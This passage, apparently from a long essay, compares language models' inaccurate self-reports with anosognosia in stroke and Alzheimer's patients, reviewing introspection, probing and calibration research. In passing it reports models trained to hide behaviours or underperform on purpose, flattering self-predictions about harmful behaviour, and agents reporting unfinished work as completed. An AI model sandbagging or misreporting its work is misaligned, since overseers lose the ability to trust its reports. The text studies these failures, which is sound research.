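Even if a probe detects the trace almost perfectly, that does not show that any part of the model uses it. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example.

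Researchers gave the model OLMo 3 32B nine short numbered sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", and altered its activations while it processed one of them, leaving the words unchanged. They then asked the model to identify that sentence, and trained a probe to identify it from the activations. OLMo's developers have published copies of the model from many stages of its training.

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
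|---|---|---|
| Early (8.4 billion tokens, or pieces of text) | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Before training, when the model's weights were still random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, more than three times the chance rate. A network with random weights has learned nothing, but a probe can still pick up the alteration because it spreads through the later computation. The same could be true of the trace that quantization leaves.

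Izawa's probes also had an advantage over the model because they learned from labelled activations of all three versions. A quantized model has only its own current activations, and nothing suggests that it keeps a record of those from before quantization. Izawa and colleagues suggest training a model to retain a record of its undamaged activations so that it could detect departures from them.

In Rubin's test, the eight unaltered sentences provide a comparison, which may be one reason the model learned to answer without special training. Rubin and colleagues also describe work by Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues in which OLMo models learned to locate random noise in their activations and places where the researchers had switched some activations off. Both changes resemble damage more than they resemble an added thought. But they also have a location, so they can stand out from their surroundings,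 whereas quantization affects the processing of every word.

Rubin's results also suggest that the models' failure to report quantization may not be permanent. The trace was there long before the model could report it, and ordinary training closed most of the gap. When the researchers altered the activations a few layers later, the released model was right only 37.7% of the time, so failure under one set of conditions does not show that a model is unable to report in general.

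### Noticing an injected concept

Other experiments suggest that models can sometimes report a change in their activations without being trained to do so. Lindsey (2026) tested this with Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey asked a model to talk about a word, such as "dust", recorded its activations in response, and subtracted its average activations for other words. The resulting pattern represents the word's concept.

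Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations, added the pattern, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to report the injection before using the word for the concept, and then name the concept. Otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own writing.

Claude Opus 4.1 detected injected patterns about 20% of the time with the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. Injecting the same patterns while the model answered unrelated questions did not make it say yes more often, so a general bias toward yes does not explain the detections.

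Some failures look a little like anosognosia. When Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept affected what the model wrote even as it denied noticing anything. Lindsey considers it possible that the model registered the injection but that something else, such as a trained impulse to refuse, kept it from saying so. But the injection may have made the word "ocean" more likely without the model registering anything about its own state.

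### A "yes" that does not reach the answer

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose intermediate layers did not match its answer. The researchers injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking whether they had injected one. With a simple question, the model's probability of saying "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one, so its answers gave almost no sign of the injection.

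The researchers then converted each layer's activations into the answer they would give if processing stopped there. Several layers before the end, "yes" was much more likely after an injection than without one. The last two or three layers weakened this signal. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect an injection, the probability of "yes" in the final answer rose to 39.9% after an injection but was 0.8% without one.

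This is better evidence of unreported information than Izawa's probe provides, because the signal already takes the form of an answer to the question and a different prompt can bring it out. But the signal isn't entirely specific to injections. After an injection, the model also became up to 25.8 percentage points more likely to say "yes" to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The explanatory document had the opposite effect on a larger Llama model, whose accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9%.

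*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B can answer "no" when asked whether it notices an injected concept. Some components produce "no" by default. Others respond to an injection by suppressing those components, and the model says "yes" only if the suppression is strong enough. Before it is trained as an assistant, the model claims to notice injections about as often when there are none as when there are some. That training seems to produce both the ability to tell the difference and a tendency not to report it, since weakening the model's general refusal behavior raised the detection rate. A small trained adjustment raised the rate by 75 percentage points on concepts not used to train it, without increasing false alarms.

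DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, surveyed 115 models and argues that developers train many of them to deny having preferences or experiences, which makes their other self-reports less trustworthy. Such training could have led Izawa's models to answer "no" by default when asked about internal modifications, even if they had some awareness of damage. But it can't easily explain their failure to choose between 16, 8 and 4 bits, because every option was an ordinary technical description.

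Izawa asked each question in 240 forms, but none of them explained how a model might detect quantization. Pearson-Vogel's results suggest trying such an explanation before concluding that the models can't report quantization.

### What are the models detecting?

Critics question whether these successes amount to self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeats Lindsey's experiment with two very large open models. The models often detected that something had happened but could not identify what. When Qwen3-235B named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected.

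In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition that left the activations alone but used the prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could tell injections from ordinary trials, but they often classified these strange prompts as injections too. They could not tell the prompts from injections even when "prompt manipulation" was one of the options. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting anything unusual rather than monitoring their own activations.

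A general alarm would still be useful for noticing a fault. A patient who knew only that something was wrong with his left side would be more aware than one who insisted that it was fine. But quantization did not reliably set off such an alarm, even though Izawa's four models included Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, which can both detect injected concepts. An injected concept is a strong, temporary disturbance, while rounding errors are usually small and always present, so a model may have nothing to contrast them with.

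Another dispute is whether models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that models can often predict which questions they will answer correctly. The results on stated confidence suggest that a model can do this partly by judging how hard a question is, which an outsider could also do.

Felix Binder and colleagues tested for privileged access by training a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it predicted that behaviour better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. Singh and colleagues accept that this may show privileged access, but point out that the model could work out what it would answer and report on that, without needing any representation of its own internal state.

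Siyuan Song and colleagues obtained negative results in two studies. In one, models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities, once the researchers allowed for how similar the models were. In the other, models estimated their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the estimates followed the style of the text rather than the real setting. Temperature, like bit-width, is a technical fact about how a model is running. But temperature takes effect only after the network has computed its probabilities, so the model can learn about it only from the text it produces. Quantization, by contrast, changes the activations themselves.

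More recent evidence is mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models do have privileged access to how they will behave, but that skill at one self-prediction task does not readily carry over to others. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

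### Training that carries over

Izawa's adapter is based on a method that has generalised much better elsewhere. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues trained hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have a known habit, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter that made each copy describe its own habit.

They tested the adapter on 56 models from another project, each of which had a hidden behaviour and had been trained not to admit it. An AI investigator that could use the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The adapter also gave some sign of hidden abilities. When attached to two models that other researchers had trained to underperform on purpose, it produced claims of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for similar models without that training.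 The adapter's main weakness is that it often makes models confess to things they don't do, as the 15.8% figure shows.

Shenoy and colleagues think their adapter mostly brings out information the model already has, because even a very small one works fairly well. Adding a fixed pattern to one layer's activations more than doubled the rate at which a smaller model described its habits correctly. They do not claim this is introspection in the strict sense.

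Shenoy and colleagues' results suggest one reason why Izawa's adapter failed on new methods. When they trained adapters for the smaller model on a single category of behaviour, the model correctly described only 1.9% of the hidden behaviours in the separate test set. Training on five categories raised this to 10.0%, though adding more did not help. Izawa's adapters learned from one or two quantization methods, and a wider range might work better. Izawa's task may also be harder, because a model already has words and concepts for playing down a fire risk but has probably not learned to describe anything like a pattern of rounding errors.

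Singh and colleagues describe another case in which training in self-report carried over. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices using randomly selected preferences, such as how much the size of a flat matters compared with its price, without stating those preferences. The model's reports of them correlated at 0.54 with the preferences that drove its choices. Training it to report some preferences accurately raised the correlation to 0.74 for others. This training also improved the model's reports of preferences it already had, on subjects that none of the training covered.

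### A hidden state that changes behaviour

Izawa and colleagues did not test whether the damaged models adjusted their behavior in any way to the damage, so they have no finding comparable to the way some of Moro's patients adjusted their grip.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) comes closer to such a case. It describes injecting a model with a "pain" state, a pattern of activations that need not involve suffering. The state changed the model's behaviour, and a probe could detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. The model could also be trained to name the state without error. Without that training, only one way of asking produced more reports of pain than matched controls did, and the difference was 2.2 percentage points.

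This combines an internal trace and an effect on behaviour with no report. But the injected pattern may have changed the behaviour directly, much as alcohol makes people unsteady whether or not they know they are drunk. The patients' grip was different because it compensated for the paralysis. A damaged model would compensate if it handed over mainly the tasks that the damage had made it fail, without reporting lower confidence that it could do them.

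## Where does the comparison with patients fail?

The comparison fails mainly because patients have lost abilities that a language model may never have had in any similar form. Before the stroke, a patient could move the arm and tell when it moved, and the stroke took away one or both of these abilities. The predictions about a single attempt at a task are less affected by this difference, because they require only a plan, a result and a report.

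### Abilities that change with the set-up

A stroke patient's left arm is paralysed whatever the doctor asks, but a model's abilities depend on its version, prompt, tools and how much computation it can use. There may therefore be no single fact to check a general claim about those abilities against.

Multiplying very large numbers is a simple example. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes arithmetic with numbers in the trillions among the tasks that models almost never get right without a tool. The product of 3,482,917,604,519 and 7,065,238,491,873 has 26 digits. A model that answers directly has to write them from left to right, although the carrying runs from right to left, and one wrong digit makes the answer wrong. With a calculator, the model only has to enter the two numbers and copy the result.

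Suppose a model says that it has a 95% chance of getting such products right. The success rates in this table are invented.

| Set-up | Success rate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator in every conversation | 98% | −3 points |
| Calculator in half of conversations | 49% | 46 points |
| No calculator | 0% | 95 points |

The model's weights and its claim are the same in every row.

The wording of a prompt can also have a large effect. When Sun and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to think about whether it needed a tool before acting, its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. The model would write that it was going to call a tool and then make no valid call.

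A model's success can also depend on the form of the answer. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. According to *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), models that had to list every move began to fail at eight disks (255 moves). *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that in preliminary tests with 15 disks (32,767 moves), leading models of the time nearly always succeeded when they could answer with a short program that prints the moves.

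Asking about an ability can change the behaviour a researcher wants to measure. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that prompting models to assess whether they needed a tool changed their tool use in up to nearly half of cases.

This undermines part of the prediction from failed updating, that a model's general claims will stay the same after repeated failures. One of Kirsch's patients said he would have no problem putting on gloves at home. He was wrong, but a model that fails without a calculator and says it would succeed with one is right. The predictions from motivated denial and from knowledge that does not reach speech still apply only if the model reports and chooses in the same set-up. The predictions about a failed comparator and the first-person view are unaffected because they concern a particular piece of work.

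The best reply is that a model has a fixed success rate once a researcher specifies its version, prompt, tools and computing limit, and the researcher can measure that rate. Patients' everyday abilities also depend on their surroundings. Climbing stairs, one of the actions in the VATA-M questionnaire, is easier with a handrail. The researcher can also remove the calculator, tell the model it is no longer available, and see whether the model's stated confidence falls. If its stated confidence is 95% both times, its report does not reflect what it can do.

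A model may contain the information it needs to report on itself more accurately. Sun and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, before a model wrote anything, whether it would fail a task without a tool. The probes' AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 across six models and stayed above 0.8 among tasks of the same difficulty level, so the probes were not just separating easy tasks from hard ones. They may still have been recognising types of task that models usually fail, which an outside observer could also learn to do.

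### A self-monitor that may never have existed

Before the stroke, a patient could tell whether his arm had moved, so researchers can ask which brain damage took that ability away and whether it comes back. But a model that reports its plan as the result may never have learned to check whether the plan was carried out.

The comparator explanation attributes anosognosia to a broken self-monitor, but a self-monitor that never existed can't break. This also weakens Schacter's idea of a cut connection between knowledge and speech. A model could still behave as each explanation predicts, but that would not show that it had lost anything. The predictions about updating, training rewards and the first-person view do not depend on an earlier, intact self-monitor.

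Evidence about treatment does not transfer either. *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness* (Bottini, Magnani and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which a weak electric current over the right premotor cortex, an area involved in planning movement, temporarily improved a patient's awareness. The improvement appeared only when the patient tried to move with open eyes. Judgements about actions the patient had not attempted stayed wrong. The temporary improvement suggests that some of the patient's original ability to monitor movement had survived. If altering a model's activations made its self-reports more accurate, the alteration could just as well have created a new ability.

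Quantization partly answers the objection, because it damages a model whose intact version is still available. But the intact versions in Izawa's experiment could not reliably describe their own state, so there was no known self-monitor to damage.

The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant is a closer parallel to an acquired deficit. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tests models' calibration by having them answer the same question many times. If 80 of 100 answers have the same meaning, a well-calibrated model will be right about 80% of the time on questions like that one. Base models, which have not yet had the assistant training, were well calibrated in this sense, even small ones. In one family of models, training on example conversations did little harm to calibration, but further training to favour the higher-rated of two answers made it much worse.

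*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their assistant versions. The assistant training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points but increased calibration error by 13.1. The calibration that the models lost was not self-monitoring, at least in the first study. A researcher who collects 100 answers can see that 80 agree, but a model writing one answer has no access to the other 99.

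Assistant training can damage other abilities as well. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests whether models can give random answers in requested proportions, such as heads 70% of the time. The researchers measured the gap between the requested and actual proportions on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. In the OLMo-2 family, the gap grew at every stage of assistant training, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.442 at the end. A researcher could ask the model at each stage how closely it would match the proportions. If its ability declined but its claims did not, that would be an unnoticed acquired deficit, although the base model was already an unreliable sampler.

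There is also some evidence that models acquire narrow self-monitors. Lindsey describes a case study in which the mechanism that registers whether a model knows about a person or thing seemed to be separate from the mechanisms that retrieve the facts. A researcher could try to damage the first mechanism while leaving the facts intact. That damage would be closer than quantization to the lesion the comparator explanation requires.

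### Self-descriptions learned from text

Models learn to talk about themselves from human writing, descriptions of earlier models and the disclaimers that developers train them to give. A false self-report may therefore repeat what a model learned from these sources and have no connection to the model's present state.

This weakens the first-person prediction most. If a model answers better when asked about AI systems in general, that may be because its training text describes them. The version of motivated denial based on training rewards survives, but rewards can lead a model to understate its abilities as well as overstate them. The other predictions are safest when they concern a recent event, such as whether a correction the model made to a file a minute ago has worked, because no training text could include that information.

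Blandfort and Pawar found that models give more flattering answers when the question names them as the subject. On six evaluations of harmful behaviour, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for capable AI agents in general. They also predicted higher exam scores for themselves, which fits the same pattern. Training that rewarded a good self-image could explain this, but the models could also have picked it up from the way people write about themselves.

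DeTure looked for trained denial in 4,595 conversations, about 40 with each of 115 models. DeTure asked each model what creative writing prompt it would choose purely for its own enjoyment, had it respond to that prompt, and then asked it questions about what its thinking had been like. An AI judge labelled denials of preferences in 11.4% of the opening answers and denials of experience in 18.0% of the closing ones.

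Denial rates varied widely around these averages. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models issued denials 82% to 95% of the time at both stages, while Meta's Llama models almost never did. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 went from 5% at the first stage to 85% at the last. The differences between developers suggest that training produces much of the denial, and GPT-5.1's jump shows that a model's denial rate can also depend heavily on the question.

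DeTure argues that these models misreport their preferences, which they demonstrate when they go on to choose a prompt. But a model that chooses a prompt when asked may only be following the request. DeTure concedes that the test measures whether self-reports are coherent, not whether they are accurate. The test also concerns experience and preferences rather than abilities, so it can't show that a model knows of a fault and denies it.

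Models may also underestimate what they can do. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) had models attempt each problem 1,024 times without tools, then gave them tools. The models often used the tools even on problems they could already solve more than 90% of the time, and performed worse as a result. The paper concludes that models misjudge the limits of their own knowledge, but habit could explain the result equally well. In Sun's experiment, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. A model that uses a calculator to multiply 235 by 48 behaves like a patient who is reluctant to attempt a task, but the model has no deficit.

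Patients' denials can also rest on old knowledge, and this is the best reply to the argument from learned speech. Bottini and colleagues suggest that patients with emergent awareness may start from general knowledge that arms move and memories of moving their own before the stroke. A model that makes a general claim from learned text and corrects it after a failed attempt would resemble these patients.

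### Memory and emotion

Stroke patients usually remember the previous day, so it is puzzling that its failures do not change what they say today. A model without a memory tool starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones. The failed-updating prediction therefore applies only within a conversation, because the model has no evidence from previous ones. The other four predictions do not require memory across conversations.

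A developer can give a model the record of its past behaviour that it lacks. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models how they had behaved in other situations, the average correlation between the models' predictions and their actual behaviour rose from 0.04 to 0.19. But a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 when it predicted their behaviour from the same records. A model with a memory tool might therefore learn about itself much as an outside observer would.

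Nobody has established that a language model feels threatened by its failures, so we can't apply motivated denial to models as Weinstein and Kahn understood it, as protection from a painful truth. The version based on training rewards still applies because it doesn't require feelings. The other four predictions also still apply.

Tests that use emotion to reveal implicit awareness are also hard to adapt to models. A model normally spends about the same amount of computation on each piece of text, so a slower response to a threatening word has no direct equivalent. The clinical results are also uncertain. *Eliciting Implicit Awareness in Alzheimer's Disease and Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Tondelli, Benuzzi and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study in which words about dementia slowed patients' responses, whatever the patients said about their condition. But the words slowed caregivers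 too, so the effect may reflect concern about dementia rather than knowledge of having it. In the 2022 paper's own experiment, patients took an average of 913 milliseconds to respond to dementia words, 900 to other negative words and 894 to neutral ones. These differences were not statistically significant.

Moro's grasping test transfers more easily to AI models because it depends on whether behaviour fits the deficit. A model's choice of tasks can provide similar evidence whether or not the model has emotions.

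Patients with anosodiaphoria admit a deficit but seem unconcerned and act as if it did not matter. *The dual-path hypothesis for the emergence of anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease* places this condition on a continuum with anosognosia. Anosodiaphoria may be a better comparison for the models in Wang's experiment, which expressed doubt but answered anyway.

### Many runs of the same weights

Each patient has one brain, but thousands of copies of a model can run at once with the same weights. If 25 models answer a questionnaire 30 times each, a researcher has 750 sets of answers but only 25 models to compare. Even these may not be independent, because some may share weights. When Blandfort and Pawar predicted a model's behaviour from that of other models, they left out any variant with the same weights.

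For many purposes, it makes sense to treat a set of weights in a fixed configuration as the patient and each run as an episode. But this can create a false contradiction between words and choices. Suppose a model states a 90% chance of success and accepts a task in half of its runs, and states a 50% chance and declines in the other half. A researcher who collects statements from one batch of runs and choices from another will find an average stated confidence of 70% but an acceptance rate of 50%. The model may appear to decline a task it says it can do, although its choice fits its statement in every run.

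This problem affects the predictions from motivated denial and from knowledge that does not reach speech, because testing either one involves comparing what a model says with what it chooses. The comparator and updating predictions are unaffected if the relevant attempts and reports occur in the same run. To test the first-person prediction, we must decide what counts as the model's own work, because a second run has the same weights as the first but no memory of doing the task.

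If a researcher asks an AI system for its chance of success and for a choice in the same conversation, whichever comes first can influence the other. Unlike a clinician, the researcher can avoid this by saving the conversation just before the decision, asking for the chance of success in one copy and letting the system choose in another. The copies are identical up to that point but can diverge by chance afterwards, so the researcher would have to repeat the procedure many times and from many starting points.

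### Alzheimer's disease and outdated self-knowledge

Anosognosia for memory loss avoids some of these problems because it does not involve a limb. *Understanding illness awareness in Alzheimer's disease* reports estimates that 20% to 41% of people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's have impaired awareness of their condition. *The Petrified Self 10 Years After* (Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi, 2020) reviews the theory that many of them rely on a self-description that was once accurate but has stopped changing.

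A patient may notice each failure, but this doesn't change his lasting store of self-knowledge, which Mograbi and Morris call the "personal data base" in their model. In one study that Lenzoni and colleagues describe, patients estimated their memory performance more accurately after a test than before it, but an hour later their estimates had returned to the earlier level. In another, memory training improved both patients' memory and their judgements of it, but they still overestimated how well they would do.

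A model that lowers its estimates after several failures and returns to its original claims in the next conversation resembles the patient, but its reset is more complete. The model resets because the new context lacks the old results, whereas the patient has lost some of his ability to form memories. Lenzoni and colleagues also warn against taking "petrified" literally. People with mild Alzheimer's can still reflect on how they have changed, and their behaviour and emotions may adapt to difficulties they do not acknowledge.

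A model's self-description can also be literally out of date. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their new self-descriptions partly described the models as they were before training.

In *Cross domain self-monitoring in anosognosia for memory loss in Alzheimer's disease* (2018), Chapman, Colvin and colleagues tested whether people who are unaware of their memory loss are poor at monitoring memory in particular. They asked 35 patients "how is your memory?" and classed 20 as unaware. The patients then heard facts about five people at a time and predicted how many of the names they would get right. Before seeing each question's answer choices, they also said whether they would know the right one.

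A separate computer game tested how well patients monitored their own movements. They moved a cursor with a mouse, but in some rounds the computer secretly took over. After each round, they said whether they or the computer had been in control.

| Measure | Unaware patients | Aware patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of answers (gamma, from −1 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Overconfidence about each set of five names | 7 points | 9 points |
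| Overconfidence about individual answers | 1 point | 2 points |
| Rounds under own control correctly identified, out of 8 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Rounds under computer control correctly identified, out of 8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Gamma, which measures discrimination, is the number of pairs of answers that a patient ranked correctly minus the number ranked wrongly, divided by their total. Ignoring ties, the unaware patients ranked about 59% of pairs correctly and the aware patients 75%. The two groups did equally well at judging who controlled the cursor, so the unaware patients' problem seems to be specific to memory.

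In the interview, the unaware patients denied having memory problems, but during the task they were no more overconfident than the aware patients, and their average forecasts were about right. This may reflect cautious guessing rather than self-knowledge, since anyone who always says "maybe" will look well calibrated if they get about half of the answers right. Most of the language models in the programming experiments had the opposite profile, being very overconfident but somewhat able to rank their chances of success. Alzheimer's disease is therefore a poor comparison for the models' pattern of errors, though a good one for their failure to update their self-knowledge.

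In *Mnemonic Monitoring in Anosognosia for Memory Loss*, Chapman, Cosentino and colleagues showed 35 patients with memory loss the names of objects, some with a picture and some with an instruction to imagine one. The 13 patients who were unaware of their memory loss were more likely than the others to say later that they had seen pictures they had only imagined. An agent that reports an intended correction as a completed one makes a similar mistake. But the unaware patients also tended to have worse memories, which could explain some of the difference.

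### Overconfidence and confabulation

Healthy people are often overconfident, and this may be the simplest comparison for much of what models do. It explains why overconfidence is common in undamaged models, and it fits Barkan and colleagues' finding that models' choices roughly followed their inflated estimates. Explaining this behavior doesn't require hidden knowledge, because a person who sincerely overrates her chances will also take on too much. Anosognosia, by contrast, should produce a blind spot for a particular deficit, perhaps alongside accurate reports about other abilities.

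Like people, models also tend to favour their own answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes evidence that assistant models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it. This fits part of the first-person prediction, but a change in confidence alone does not show that the model is better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

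Ordinary overconfidence is less useful for explaining false accounts of what has happened. Confabulation, in which a person sincerely gives an invented account, may explain these better. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers comparing four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. Miles Turpin and colleagues found a similar effect in language models in 2023. When the correct answer to every example in a prompt was "A", the models often switched to "A" on a new question and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. These explanations were misleading even though no ability had been lost and nobody was denying a deficit.

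*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example where confabulation is hard to tell from a comparator failure. The small model Qwen3-4B attempted the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks, which takes at least 127 moves. It made an illegal move at step 23, then more invalid moves, and at step 63 stated that all the disks had reached the last peg. It may have reported its goal as the result, or it may have ended with the sentence that solutions usually end with. A researcher could show the model the same list of moves, say that another player made them, and ask where the disks are. If the model still gets the answer wrong, it may be unable to follow the moves.

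Implicit awareness in anosognosia, unlike overconfidence or confabulation, gives a reason to expect a model to say it can do the particular tasks it would fail, yet avoid them or adapt to them.
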